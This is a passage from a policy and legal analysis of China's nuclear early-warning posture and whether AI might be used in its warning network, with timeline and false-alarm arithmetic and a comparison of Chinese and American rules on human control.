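A CCW protocol would not normally cover nuclear weapons, but the general laws of war do. In 1994 the General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The court answered in July 1996 with an advisory opinion, which is influential but not binding. Of the five recognized nuclear powers, only China did not submit arguments.

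The judges found no treaty or custom that bans nuclear weapons as such. They agreed unanimously that any use must comply with international humanitarian law, including the principle of distinction. They split seven to seven on the main question, and the court's president cast the deciding vote. The court held that using nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the laws of war, but that it could not decide whether their use would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. A nuclear-armed government is likely to say that any situation in which it would use nuclear weapons is such a case.

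The court left open whether Protocol I itself applies to nuclear weapons. Britain and France declared when they joined that the Protocol's new rules cover only conventional weapons. China made no such declaration, and its only reservation concerned extradition. Many lawyers think the states negotiated the Protocol on the shared understanding that it would not cover nuclear weapons, so China may not have thought a declaration necessary. But on a plain reading of the text, China has a weaker case than Britain or France for arguing that Article 36 does not apply to a new nuclear missile.

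That reading would cause China problems unrelated to AI. The Protocol forbids reprisals against civilians, even by a state whose own civilians have been attacked. A small nuclear force that deters by threatening to retaliate against cities would be very hard to reconcile with this ban.

Whether software counts as a weapon would also matter, since Article 36 covers a "weapon, means or method of warfare". A program that picks a missile's target probably qualifies, but the case is much more doubtful for one that only reports an incoming attack. The American directive similarly covers weapon systems but excludes unarmed platforms.

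Under a test that requires all five of China's features, an automatic nuclear launcher that never learned would not be an unacceptable weapon. A machine that fired a state's missiles whenever sensors detected nuclear explosions, and that nobody could switch off, would be lethal, fully autonomous, impossible to stop and about as indiscriminate as a weapon can be. But if it followed a fixed rule, it would lack the fifth feature, self-evolution.

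The general laws of war would help more, because firing the missiles at cities would violate distinction whether a person or a machine gave the order. But they are little help with a false warning, because distinction, proportionality and precautions govern what an attacker may hit and how. The separate law of self-defence covers whether a state was under attack. Neither body of law requires a person to check the radar data before a leader sees it.

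## Whether a faster nuclear response pushes China to automate warning

The laws of war leave China free to decide who checks a missile warning, and how carefully. Its traditional plan was to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards, which allowed plenty of time for checking. China now appears to be building the ability to launch before incoming missiles land. That would leave only minutes to check a warning, which gives China a reason to let software do more of the work.

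### From the radar to the launch unit

A March 2024 report by Wood, Stone and Corbett for the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a US Air Force research centre, is one of the more detailed public accounts of Chinese NC3. In Saalman's summary of it, command decisions come from the Joint Operations Command Centre in Beijing. Orders for a nuclear campaign would most likely go from the CMC straight to the launch units, bypassing the joint commands that run conventional campaigns. The theatre commands and the services have other command posts underground, on road vehicles or in aircraft, presumably so that some would survive an attack.

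Warnings may take a longer route than nuclear orders, which skip the joint theatre command posts. Wood, Stone and Corbett describe a growing network of satellites and radars, some designed to find stealth aircraft or low-flying cruise missiles. The theatre command posts would collect and analyse the data. If so, they would help to decide what Beijing hears about an attack.

The PLA's reorganisation in April 2024, a month after the report, probably changed part of this. Two accounts disagree about who had the large warning radars before then. Cheng (2025), in *Continuity and Change in China's Nuclear Posture*, writes that the Strategic Support Force ran them until China dissolved that force in 2024, and expects the CMC to oversee them more closely now. The Diplomat's *How China Integrated the PLA's Aerospace-Related Forces* (2025) infers from newly released images that the radars came from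 the air force and now belong to the Aerospace Force, which handles space operations.

Much of this picture comes from foreigners. The table separates what Chinese texts support from what outsiders have inferred.

| Part of the system | Where the claim comes from |
|---|---|
| The CMC directly commands nuclear missile units | PLA histories and textbooks; the November 2025 white paper |
| China is improving early warning and rapid response | The November 2025 white paper |
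| Nuclear orders would skip the joint commands | A judgement by Wood, Stone and Corbett, who write "most likely" |
| China has large radars for missile warning | US government assessments and outside researchers |
| The TJS satellites watch for missile launches | Foreign inference; China calls them communications satellites |
| AI would help to sort the warning data | Saalman's expectation |

### The evidence for early-warning counterstrike

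Early-warning counterstrike (预警反击) means launching nuclear missiles after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. It resembles what Americans call launch on warning, and it departs from China's traditional plan to retaliate only after being hit. Cheng, writing at Lawrence Livermore, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, judges that China is now probably adopting it for some of its silos, with political leaders still giving the order to launch.

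Most of the evidence comes from the Pentagon's annual report on the PLA. In the latest edition, released on 23 December 2025, the Pentagon writes that China probably launched two more early-warning satellites in 2024 and early 2025. The satellites sense heat from rocket engines. They can reportedly detect an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) within 90 seconds of launch and send an alert to a command centre within three to four minutes. Large radars could then confirm the alert while the missile was still thousands of kilometres away. Cheng lists five radar sites, from Korla in the far west to Shandong on the coast.

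The department also reports that in December 2024 the PLA fired several ICBMs in quick succession from a training centre, as it would need to do to empty its silos before an attack landed. Liang (2026) notes in *Beijing Fills Missile Silos, Claims Continuity* that the Pentagon had described a similar test in September 2023. China's three new missile fields have about 320 silos, and the department estimates that China has loaded more than 100 of them with DF-31 missiles, which burn solid fuel and so need no fuelling before launch.

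Some of these signs have other explanations. A country that planned to retaliate only after an attack would also want to fire quickly, before a second wave arrived. In September 2024 China fired a DF-31B about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific. The department thinks the PLA was practising a show of nuclear strength, while the analyst Decker Eveleth, whom Cheng cites, suggests it may have been simulating an early-warning counterstrike. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) lists the DF-31B as the missile for the 90-silo field near Yulin, but China launched this one from Hainan, far from any of the new fields.

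The biggest constraint on a fast Chinese response is the warheads. Kristensen (2026) estimates, with "considerable uncertainty", that only about 34 Chinese warheads were on missiles in January 2026, and some of those may have been on submarines. If that is right, most of the missiles in the new silos had no nuclear warhead, so launching them within minutes of a warning would accomplish nothing. China would first have to bring warheads out of storage, probably during a crisis, and American satellites might well detect this.

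The Pentagon credits China only with "progress on its attempts to achieve" the capability and expects the PLA to keep refining it for the rest of the decade. According to Cheng, the American researchers David Logan and Phillip Saunders think China already meets the technical requirements or nearly does.

China has not given a direct answer. When a reporter asked about the silos, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian accused Washington of inventing a "pretext for speeding up the upgrade of US nuclear power", The Edge Singapore reported, but he did not address the details. Meng, Xu-Pan and Gao (2025), in *A self-defeating China report from the Pentagon*, a commentary in the state-run China Daily, dismissed the Pentagon's report as rushed and outdated. The report is shorter than earlier editions, but Korda (2026), in *The Pentagon's (Slimmed Down) 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that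 the new format concentrates on new information, so the Pentagon has not necessarily abandoned the older claims it left out.

The evidence makes it likely that China wants the option to launch on warning. It is much weaker evidence that China could use the option today, and it doesn't show that leaders would choose to use it rather than wait.

### How many minutes are left

The timeline below shows what a Chinese leader would face if missiles were heading for the silo fields. Only the first detection and the alert come from the Pentagon's figures. The rest assumes that an ICBM takes 30 minutes to fly 10,000 kilometres, a submarine's missile takes 15 minutes from the Pacific, and officers need four minutes to assess the alert and reach the leader. It also assumes that the order has to go out six minutes before impact so that crews can check it, launch and get the missiles clear.

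| Event | ICBM from the United States | Missile from a submarine |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite detects the launch | 1.5 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Alert reaches a command centre | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| Radar confirms the attack | 18 minutes | About 5 minutes |
| Officers finish and reach the leader | 8 minutes | 8 minutes |
| Last moment to give the order | 24 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Impact | 30 minutes | 15 minutes |
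| **Time left for the leader** | **16 minutes, or 6 after radar confirmation** | **1 minute** |

Radar confirms the ICBM late because the missile must first come within range. At an average of about 333 kilometres a minute, it is still 4,000 kilometres away 12 minutes before impact. Waiting for radar confirmation therefore cuts the leader's time to consider a satellite alert from 16 minutes to six.

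According to Cheng, Kristensen has estimated that an early-warning posture would leave China only "a couple of minutes" to deliberate. That is close to the time China would have if the missile were launched from a submarine, but it seems too pessimistic for one fired from North America.

A committee would find it difficult to decide even in six minutes. If Cunningham is right that both the CMC and the Politburo Standing Committee must approve a launch, their members would have to join a secure call, hear the evidence and agree. In practice the decision would probably fall to Xi. He could save time by authorising officers in advance to launch, but Cheng expects him to be reluctant.

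Automating the assessment looks attractive by comparison. If software cut the assessment from four minutes to one, the leader would have four minutes instead of one in the submarine case. In the ICBM case, the leader would have 19 minutes instead of 16, which is hardly worth a new source of error. The argument for automation is therefore strongest where people have the least time to notice a mistake, and the time saved would be taken from the officers who would otherwise check for mistakes.

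The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organisation, describes this dilemma. A machine that misreads its data and starts a counterattack could cause a war, but if people stop to confirm the data, the counterattack may come too late.

A faster response does not strictly require AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could both launch on warning decades ago, with computers far weaker than a modern phone. A program with fixed rules can spot a hot rocket plume fairly easily. AI would be more useful for interpreting a confusing set of signals.

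### Why most alerts would be false

Most alarms from an accurate warning system can be false if attacks are rare enough. Suppose the software detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives a false alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless signals, and that 1 in 10,000 of the suspicious signals it examines comes from a real attack. About 10 in every 11 alarms would then be false.

Out of a million such signals, 100 are attacks, and the software detects 99 of them. It also raises the alarm for about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless signals. So about 9 percent of the roughly 1,099 alerts are actual attacks.

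The software is the same in every row of this table, but the result depends heavily on the prior, which is how likely an attack was before the alert.

| Chance of an attack before the alert | Chance that the alert is real |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% |
| 1 in 10 | 99% |

In a crisis, a leader who already thought an attack quite likely could reasonably treat the same alert as almost certain to be real. The danger is that this prior belief is a human guess about an enemy's intentions. If advisers exaggerated the threat, putting the chance of an attack at 1 in 100 when it was really 1 in 10,000, the leader would think an alert was 91 percent likely to be real when the right figure was 9 percent.

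The table also uses the same false-alarm rate for a crisis, when the rate would probably be higher. In a war over Taiwan, there would be conventional missiles, decoys and aircraft in the sky, and jamming would interfere with sensors. If the software then raised a false alarm for 5 percent of harmless signals, an alert would be real only about 17 percent of the time, even with a prior of 1 in 100. Cheng mentions the risk that China could mistake a conventional strike for a nuclear one.

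A leader who saw "99 percent" on a screen might not know that this was the software's detection rate, the chance of an alert if there is an attack. The leader needs to know the chance of an attack if there is an alert, and the two can differ by a factor of ten.

### What AI could improve, and what it could spoil

A second sensor makes warning more reliable if it doesn't fail for the same reasons as the first. If a radar met that condition and was as accurate as the satellite, the chance that a reported attack is real would rise from 9 percent with the satellite alone to 99 percent when both report one. The American system works on this principle, which specialists call dual phenomenology. Cheng lists it as an option for China, along with waiting until after the first explosions.

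AI could make such comparisons faster by matching a satellite's heat signal to a radar track and discarding signals that don't fit. But if the same program interprets both sets of data, one flaw can produce two false reports, so the second sensor may no longer be an independent check. If half of the satellite's false alarms then showed up as radar alarms too, the chance that a double alert is real would fall from 99 percent to about 16 percent, although the screen would still show two sensors in agreement.

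Something like this happened in the United States in November 1979, without any AI. A training scenario got into the live computers of the North American warning centre, and they showed a large Soviet attack. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations and found no sign of one. They could check because the raw data was still available separately from the combined picture.

Glide vehicles are harder for existing warning systems to handle than ballistic missiles, so AI might help more with them. A ballistic missile follows a predictable arc once its engines stop. A glide vehicle manoeuvres, and it flies lower, so the curve of the Earth hides it from ground radar for longer. At a height of 50 kilometres, it would come into a radar's view about 900 kilometres away, and at three kilometres a second it would arrive five minutes later. Software that learned how such vehicles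 turn could narrow down the likely targets sooner than an officer could, but it could not tell whether the vehicle carried a nuclear warhead.

The training data would also be lopsided. Engineers can train the software on hundreds of real rocket launches, including satellite launches and missile tests, so it should become very good at recognising a rocket. But they have no recordings of any nuclear missile attack, so they would have to use simulations to teach it the most important judgement, whether a launch is an attack. The software would then learn the simulation designers' assumptions about how the United States would start a war.

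An enemy could also corrupt the data on purpose. In the EastWest Institute's *Lora Saalman on How Artificial Intelligence Will Impact China's Nuclear Strategy*, Saalman warned that shorter decision times and greater reliance on outside information create openings for miscalculation and for manipulation by "external malicious actors". An attacker would want to hide a real strike, while a third party hoping to provoke a war would want to fake one. China might have very little time to work out whether either had broken into its computers, and if so, which one.

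A duty officer is supposed to catch such errors. If the officer rejected 90 percent of false alerts and passed on 95 percent of real ones, the chance that an alert was real would rise from 9 percent before review to about 48 percent for those passed on.

Automation bias can remove the benefit of the officer's review, especially if the officer has only two minutes and fears punishment for overruling a correct alert. If the officer approves everything, the chance that the alert is real stays at 9 percent. The leader may then be worse off than with no officer at all, because an alert that both the computer and the duty officer have confirmed sounds more convincing.

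The PLA could test whether its officers catch false alerts by secretly inserting some into exercises and counting how many the officers reject. If they reject almost none, human review does little to stop false alarms. China has not published any such test.

### The fear of missing a real attack

Every warning system has to balance false positives, which are alarms when there is no attack, against false negatives, which are attacks that raise no alarm. Designers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other.

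Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) argues that China worries more about missing a real attack (a false negative) than about a false alarm. It draws on 904 Chinese technical writings about AI, which focus mainly on avoiding false negatives, in contrast with American military analysts. The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds a similar emphasis in the 2020 edition of *Science of Military Strategy*. The textbook treats rapid response and keeping land-based missiles on high alert as requirements for developing the nuclear force, but barely mentions false alarms. The foundation suggests that this priority may weaken safeguards against mistakes.

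If engineers built this preference into software, it would produce many more false alarms. Suppose they made the program in the earlier example more sensitive, so that it detected 99.9 percent of attacks but gave false alarms for 1 percent of harmless signals. Out of a million signals, it would miss about one fewer attack and raise 9,000 more false alarms. The chance that an alert was real would fall from 9 percent to 1 percent.

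Chinese engineers have a sensible reason to think this way. For most of its nuclear history, China had few weapons and poor early warning, and it faced an opponent with far more weapons and much better warning. An attack it failed to detect might have left it with nothing to fire back.

Even so, the 904 papers are weaker evidence than they may seem. People who build detectors in any country naturally write about failures to detect, so part of the contrast may come from comparing Chinese engineers with American strategists. The papers are also at least eight years old. And Wu Riqiang judges that China built its command system more to prevent mistaken launches than to guarantee intended ones, which suggests the opposite priority. Both could be true, since China may have designed its launch procedures when its leaders mainly feared accidents, and may be designing its warning network now that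 they also fear a surprise attack.

The two priorities would be compatible as long as launch procedures stayed slow. A sensitive alarm does little harm if nobody can fire until someone has driven a warhead to the missile. It becomes dangerous if China puts warheads on its silo missiles without making the alarm less sensitive.

### Could China simply wait?

The Chinese experts who met Americans in Shanghai in 2024 argued that a larger nuclear force removes the need to launch on warning. If they are right, a larger force also reduces the need for AI, because a leader could ignore an uncertain alert and respond after the explosions.

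The new silos protect China's missiles better than they seem to, because an attacker who cannot tell which of the roughly 350 silos hold missiles has to aim at all of them. At two warheads per silo, that takes about 700 warheads. If the attack destroyed nine silos in ten, about ten of the roughly 100 loaded ones would survive. Liang counts around 140 other Chinese ICBMs in older silos and on trucks.

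China's submarines are improving as well. On 6 July 2026, a Chinese submarine fired a missile, probably a JL-2, to its full range of more than 7,200 kilometres, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The Pentagon believes the longer-range JL-3 has already replaced the JL-2 on patrol.

The size of a reported attack would also help China recognise a false alarm. Destroying its silos would take hundreds of warheads, so a report of five incoming missiles is either wrong or describes an attack that most of the force would survive. Petrov reportedly reasoned much like this in 1983. A leader could adopt a rule never to launch on warning of a small attack. This would prevent many accidents, but it would not protect against a false alarm like the one in 1979, which showed a large attack.

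Waiting puts China's stored warheads at risk, and extra launchers don't fix that. The Washington Times (2026) reports that a March 2026 study by the China Aerospace Studies Institute found China's mountain warhead stores vulnerable to American strikes or disruption. The study describes a central site in the Qinling Mountains. If an attack cut the roads and railways out of the mountains, surviving launchers might have nothing to fire. China can reduce this risk by spreading warheads among its missile units before a war, but it then loses the delay that protects it against launching on a false alarm.

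China's leaders may also want both to be able to survive an attack and to be able to launch before one lands. Washington Examiner's *Red alert*, an opinion article with an alarmed tone, mentions satellite images from May 2026 of more than 80 new launch pads and hardened command centres near the Hami silos. The article does not establish that the pads are for mobile launchers. If they are, they would suggest that China is spending heavily on survival while it learns to launch on warning.

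The argument for waiting is stronger on the merits. Ten surviving silo missiles, plus some on trucks and submarines, could destroy many American cities, and few presidents would gamble on missile defence stopping them all. But this is an outsider's calculation, and China's leaders would have to believe it themselves when they may have just learned that their submarines are being followed. The Pentagon thinks they are preparing for the possibility that they won't believe it.

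A faster response pushes China to automate, but mostly in detecting and sorting signals, where software already outperforms people. It gives China much less reason to automate the decision to respond. The leader has little time because of physics and the need to confirm the warning. Letting a machine decide instead would save only a few minutes, and it would require Xi to give up a power he has shown no sign of giving up.

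### Looking for AI in the warning network

Seven years after Kania considered how the PLA might use AI in early warning, there is still no public evidence that it has done so. The Pentagon's December 2025 account of the satellites, radars and silos does not mention AI, and neither does the Chinese white paper's passage on improving "strategic early warning". The closest evidence in Saalman's survey is the Air Force Early Warning Academy's research on hypersonic weapons, but published research does not show that the PLA has put the work into use.

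Better evidence would have to connect a machine-learning system to a known part of the warning network. A tender from the Aerospace Force for software to classify missile tracks would do this if it named the radar or described the data. So would a technical paper that used recordings from the radar at Korla, especially if its authors worked there. A foreign intelligence agency could also publish specific findings, though readers would have to take them partly on trust.

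None of these would show how much authority the software had. The most useful document for that would be the display manual for a duty officer's screen, which would show whether the officer can open the raw satellite and radar data, and whether an alert goes to Beijing if the officer does nothing.

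## What secrecy allows a legal comparison to conclude

Lawyers who compare countries usually want to know the text of a rule, who applies it and what those people do in practice. In 1910 the American jurist Roscoe Pound called the text "law in books" and the practice "law in action". The display manual for a duty officer's screen would interest these lawyers because it would show what human control requires of someone at work.

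Suppose a rule requires an officer to look at the raw radar data before passing on a missile alert. Lawyers could learn from the text whether the rule has exceptions, but they would also need to know who can waive it and whether officers still look at the data after the software has been right for two years. Two countries could have the same written rule and behave quite differently.

In China's case, outsiders can see almost none of this. Nouwens finds that nobody can accurately measure how far the PLA has integrated AI, because reliable information is scarce. Legal researchers have an even harder job than people who study AI adoption, who can at least examine some software purchase contracts.

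### Why the Chinese record is hard to reach

China's Law on Guarding State Secrets, revised in 2024, lists national defence and the activities of the armed forces among the matters that can be state secrets. It has three grades of secrecy, which normally last up to 10, 20 or 30 years, and it leaves the PLA's secrecy rules to the CMC. The revision also requires officials to protect "work secrets", information that is not a state secret but could cause harm if disclosed. China's regulation on open government information covers administrative agencies but not the PLA.

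The law also discourages people from talking. Giving state secrets to foreigners can bring life in prison, or death in the gravest cases. In 2010 a Beijing court sentenced Xue Feng, an American geologist, to eight years in prison over the purchase of a commercial database on Chinese oil wells. Officials reportedly classified the database only after the sale. A Chinese scholar who knew how the Rocket Force handles missile alerts would have good reason not to discuss it at a conference.

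Foreign researchers have lost access to some material that was never secret. In April 2023 CNKI, China's largest academic database, suspended many foreign institutions' access to dissertations and conference papers, which might describe, for example, the data used to train a radar program. Anyone who counts Chinese papers on military AI from abroad may now mistake lost access for declining interest. Chinese courts also put fewer judgments online, about 5 million in 2023 compared with about 19 million in 2020. Saalman found that online references to nuclear disarmament in coverage of India's AI summits have also been disappearing.

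Even when a PLA text is available, its authority is often unclear. The Academy of Military Science and the National Defense University have each published books called *Science of Military Strategy*, and foreigners often cite either as PLA doctrine. The CMC issues the actual operational doctrine but does not publish it. A textbook that officers must study deserves more weight than one colonel's article. But if two textbooks disagreed about launching on warning, an outsider couldn't tell which the Rocket Force followed.

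Translation introduces further errors. The Chinese word 安全 means both "safety" and "security", so an "AI 安全 incident" could be a malfunction or a break-in. Two governments that promised to report such incidents could expect reports of different events. Official English versions can also include promises that the Chinese lacks, as with the defence ministry statement reported in Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026).

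American and Chinese experts have tried to reduce the confusion by listing each side's definitions in parallel. Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared in August 2024 and had gained only ten more terms by January 2026. In October 2025, Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) reported that the two sides still had no agreed glossary and that Americans do not use the term "meaningful human control". The second claim is roughly true of the Pentagon but not of Congress, where members of both parties used the phrase in a 2023 bill on nuclear launches that never became law.

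Some Chinese writing about military AI is about the United States. Saalman lists papers from the Academy of Military Science, a large state electronics company and several universities that examine American work on swarms, generative AI and human-machine teams. Chinese sentences often leave out the subject, so a translated line about "building an intelligent command system" may describe the Pentagon's plans. A reader can check which systems are named, whether the footnotes cite American sources, and whether the author recommends anything for 我军 ("our military"). Studying a rival's system can lead China to copy it, but a paper describing that system is not evidence that China has started to do so.

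### How an Indian ship system became Chinese

A June 2026 Irregular Warfare Center paper is a good example of how errors spread. In it, Sara Nazir and Farwa Imtiaz write that SIPRI's survey documents China's integration of AI into "warship management systems" and "threat pattern evaluation using large language models". In the survey, Saalman lists both under India, and neither appears in the chapter on Chinese systems. On the next page, Nazir and Imtiaz credit India with much the same two systems and cite the same survey.

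Besides the country, the claim's certainty and apparent meaning changed. Saalman writes only that India's navy "is thought to be" adding AI to a shipboard system for its next warships, citing a 2023 paper from an Indian think tank. The survey's own summary omits that doubt, as it does for some Chinese systems. The shipboard system monitors and controls a ship's propulsion, electrical and damage-control systems, but a reader who saw "warship management" in a paragraph about China's nuclear build-up would probably imagine software that runs a battle.

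The second claim departs further from its source. Saalman writes, without a citation, that India has made progress in several kinds of data processing, including threat pattern evaluation, "as well as in LLMs" (large language models). Nazir and Imtiaz combine these two separate items and so describe software that uses a language model to judge threats. Saalman does not describe such a system in India or China. The nearest Chinese example is the experimental military AI that researchers connected to Ernie Bot and Spark.

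This was probably an honest mistake, since the survey covers three countries under similar headings. But the claim about China, if true, would be some of the best public evidence that the PLA uses AI to assess threats, which researchers looking for AI in its warning network hope to find. Another writer could cite the paper in good faith, and a third could then cite both as independent sources. The paper carries a notice that its views are not those of the center or the US government, but later writers are likely to leave that out.

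Anyone can catch this error in a few minutes, because SIPRI's survey is free and in English. They only have to find the cited passage and check which country it is about and how confident the original wording was. Very few readers could check a claim that rested on a Chinese dissertation CNKI no longer shows to foreigners.

### Does a weaker nuclear power need secrecy?

China's main argument for secrecy is that a country with fewer nuclear weapons has to hide them. Suppose a country has 40 missile trucks and 400 places to put them. An attacker who doesn't know where the trucks are and fires one warhead at each of 100 places would destroy about ten trucks. An attacker who knew every location could aim two warheads at each truck and destroy nearly all of them with 80. Secrecy is therefore worth more to this country than another 20 trucks. A much larger power can publish more about its forces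 because it would still have plenty left after an attack.

AI strengthens this argument because it helps an attacker combine small pieces of information. One photograph of a tunnel entrance may be harmless, but software that compares thousands of photographs with road maps and fuel deliveries might find the trucks. The Tsinghua researchers Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng recommended deception partly because it would help a country conceal its retaliatory forces.

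Critics reply that secrecy makes other countries plan for the worst. The Pentagon estimates that China has loaded 100 or more of its roughly 320 new silos, but a cautious American planner has to consider that all of them might be loaded, which would mean up to 220 more missiles. If the United States responded with more warheads or better missile defences, China could conclude that its own "minimum" had gone up.

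Something like this may already be happening. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026. Perry World House, an international affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, lists American worries about China's build-up among the main obstacles to extending the treaty, along with the war in Ukraine. It also describes China's missile test in July 2026 as a reminder of how uncertain China's motives are. This only partly supports the critics, because the build-up itself is visible by satellite, and the United States might have reacted much the same way if China had explained it fully.

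Each argument is right about some facts. China protects its ability to retaliate by keeping secret where its launchers are, which routes orders take and what threshold triggers a sensor's alarm. The name of the office that reviews new weapons seems much less useful to an attacker. Some facts fall in between. Publishing a rule that two sensors must agree before a leader sees an alert would reassure other countries, but it would also show an enemy that blinding one sensor might be enough to block the alert.

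India is a useful counterexample because its arsenal is much smaller than China's. Saalman notes that India's 2003 statement on nuclear command disclosed that a cabinet committee reviews and approves alternative chains of command for retaliation. The statement did not name the people in those chains. Foreigners therefore know that India has planned for the death of its leaders, but an attacker can't use the statement to identify their successors. China could publish a similar sentence at little risk.

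### What silence and publication prove

China may require officers to check missile alerts even if it has published no such rule. The absence of a published rule is evidence against one only to the extent that the government would normally publish it. Suppose a researcher initially thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a country has such a rule. If the country would publish a rule like this only one time in five, finding none lowers the chance to about 44 percent. If it would publish nine times in ten, the chance falls to about 9 percent.

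The test is the same for every country, but it gives different results because governments differ in how much they publish. Outsiders can infer very little from China's silence about nuclear procedures, but they can usually infer more from American silence about a weapons policy, though less when it concerns nuclear orders. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower secretly authorized some commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach the president. The government did not declassify the main documents for about four decades, so a foreign lawyer who relied on American public statements in 1960 would have been wrong about who could order a nuclear strike.

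Published rules can also mislead, because people break them. The US Air Force had detailed written procedures for handling nuclear warheads in August 2007, when a crew at Minot Air Force Base in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber. The bomber flew them to Louisiana, and for about 36 hours nobody noticed that the warheads were missing. Several people had skipped required checks. A rule that an officer must review AI alerts could fail in the same way, especially if the alerts were nearly always harmless.

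Researchers also need to judge both countries by the same standard. Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration* reports that neither country joined the declaration at the February 2026 summit in A Coruña, where China's delegate explained his country's idea of "human-centered military artificial intelligence". If refusing to join shows that China wants uncontrolled weapons, it shows the same about the United States. Someone who treats a PLA colonel's article as Chinese policy should also treat an American colonel's essay as US policy. Lim's count of PLA Daily articles is a better guide to Chinese views than any single article, though it does not show what the PLA's orders require.

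### China and the United States on five questions

The table uses four labels. "Published rule" means a legal or military text that outsiders can read. "Declared policy" means a public statement that creates no clear legal duty. "Inferred practice" means practice that researchers have deduced from indirect evidence, and "unknown" means that the public record doesn't support a confident answer.

The first question is about authority, which people often confuse with equipment. The Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* separates the two. American doctrine defines nuclear command and control as the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, while NC3 also includes the communications needed to exercise that authority.

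| Question | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who may order nuclear use? | Published rule: the CMC commands the armed forces. Inferred practice: Xi decides, perhaps with the Politburo Standing Committee. Unknown: who could act if he were killed. | Published rule: the president alone. Unknown: whether any commander now holds authority in advance. |
| What does human control cover? | Declared policy: the decision to use nuclear weapons, and "relevant weapon systems". Unknown: whether it covers warning and assessment. | Declared policy: "informing and executing" the president's decisions. Published rule: a 2024 statute on carrying them out, worded as "should". Unknown: which steps a person must check. |
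| Does anyone review new weapons? | Published rule: Additional Protocol I requires it. Unknown: whether the PLA does it, and who is responsible. | Published rule: Pentagon lawyers do, and senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons. Unknown: most of the results. |
| Who investigates breaches? | Inferred practice: Party committees, military prosecutors and the CMC's discipline inspectors. Unknown: who would investigate a software failure. | Published rule: commanders, inspectors general and military investigators. Unknown: whether AI has ever caused a breach in nuclear command. |
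| Who can check? | Published rule: the legislature may oversee the CMC. Inferred practice: nobody independent of Xi does. | Published rule: Congress and its auditors. Unknown: much of what they learn, because they hear it in private. |

According to a Reuters story in Military Times, Bessent described a November 2026 agreement on military decisions. The table leaves it out because neither government has published its text.

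The United States has published more rules than China, mostly about who reviews, investigates and oversees. More people would have the power to question an American official who let software hide radar data from officers. But the table does not show that American officers check missile alerts more carefully than Chinese ones. Both countries rely mainly on declarations to describe what human control covers, and neither has published the procedure a warning officer follows.

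The American record also has gaps. The Trump administration did not issue a nuclear posture review in 2025. It renewed the human-in-the-loop promise in its May 2026 treaty report, but that is a poor replacement for a full review, which would normally also explain what the weapons are for and how the government sees its rivals.

American terms are unsettled too. In October 2023 a State Department advisory board urged the government to resist the phrase "human control", because it implies that somebody supervises a weapon until it hits. In November 2024 Biden used the phrase with Xi. American promises about nuclear weapons use the word "loop", but Saalman reports that a former Pentagon official who helped draft the American directive on autonomous weapons says the directive deliberately avoids it.

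Foreign diplomats can more easily tell which office to contact about AI in China than in the United States. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) reports that AI is a formal responsibility of the Chinese Foreign Ministry's arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, while several American agencies share the subject. However, the Chinese department does not command the PLA and may not know the answers to diplomats' questions.

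### What governments could safely reveal

Perry World House began a project in November 2026 to find agreements on AI and nuclear weapons that China might accept. Much military AI has commercial origins, and companies have already published some of the standards and tests for this technology. One of the project's more promising ideas is that governments could refer to these in an agreement without describing a classified program.

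Both countries could promise that any software that estimates the chance of an attack must pass a published calibration test. If the software reports 90 percent confidence on a thousand test cases, it should be right about 900 times. Each country would run the test in secret on its own data, so an enemy would learn almost nothing about the radars, but engineers in both countries would have a specific number to meet.

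Outsiders could not confirm the result, and a commercial standard offers little guidance on nuclear attack, for which there is no real data. A public requirement would still help people inside each system, because an engineer who objected to a bad program could cite it.

Perry World House also argues that the speed of AI progress is a smaller obstacle than people think, since armed forces absorb new technology slowly and an agreement could stay useful for years. This is plausible for nuclear command, where equipment often stays in service for decades, but less convincing for ordinary decision support, because many PLA projects in 2023 and 2024 had deadlines of three to six months.

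Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*, from September 2026, pairs proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University in Shanghai. AsiaOne reports that Jiang wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries cannot use the same words to justify different amounts of automation. Of all their proposals, this one would help legal comparison most. It would be most useful if it specified practical details, such as whether an officer must see the raw data and whether an alert goes forward if nobody responds. A definition that only called for "appropriate" human involvement would make comparison no easier than it is now.

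Jiang would also forbid AI to attack nuclear command systems autonomously, and Sisson would let only humans start AI-enabled cyberattacks on them. These limits would reveal no secrets and might prevent a disaster, but they would be very hard to verify. Investigators who found hostile code in a warning network might never learn whether a person or a program had sent it.

Jiang also proposes a military hotline for AI incidents. One government could use it to say that a strange operation was accidental or still under investigation before the other treated it as an attack. Existing hotlines have a discouraging record. Chinese officials refused American calls in February 2023, when a Chinese balloon crossed the United States. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University explains that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk to the Americans until the top leaders have settled on a response, which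 can take days.

Routine messages could partly solve this problem. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) uses as its model the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987, though Al-Sayed warns against copying their limitations. The American and Russian centres operate around the clock, and for decades their staff have mostly exchanged notices in fixed formats, including notices of missile launches. A duty officer can send such a notice without asking the country's leader what it should say. China has some experience with launch notices, since it agreed in 2009 to exchange them with Russia, and it gave Washington some warning of its September 2024 missile test.

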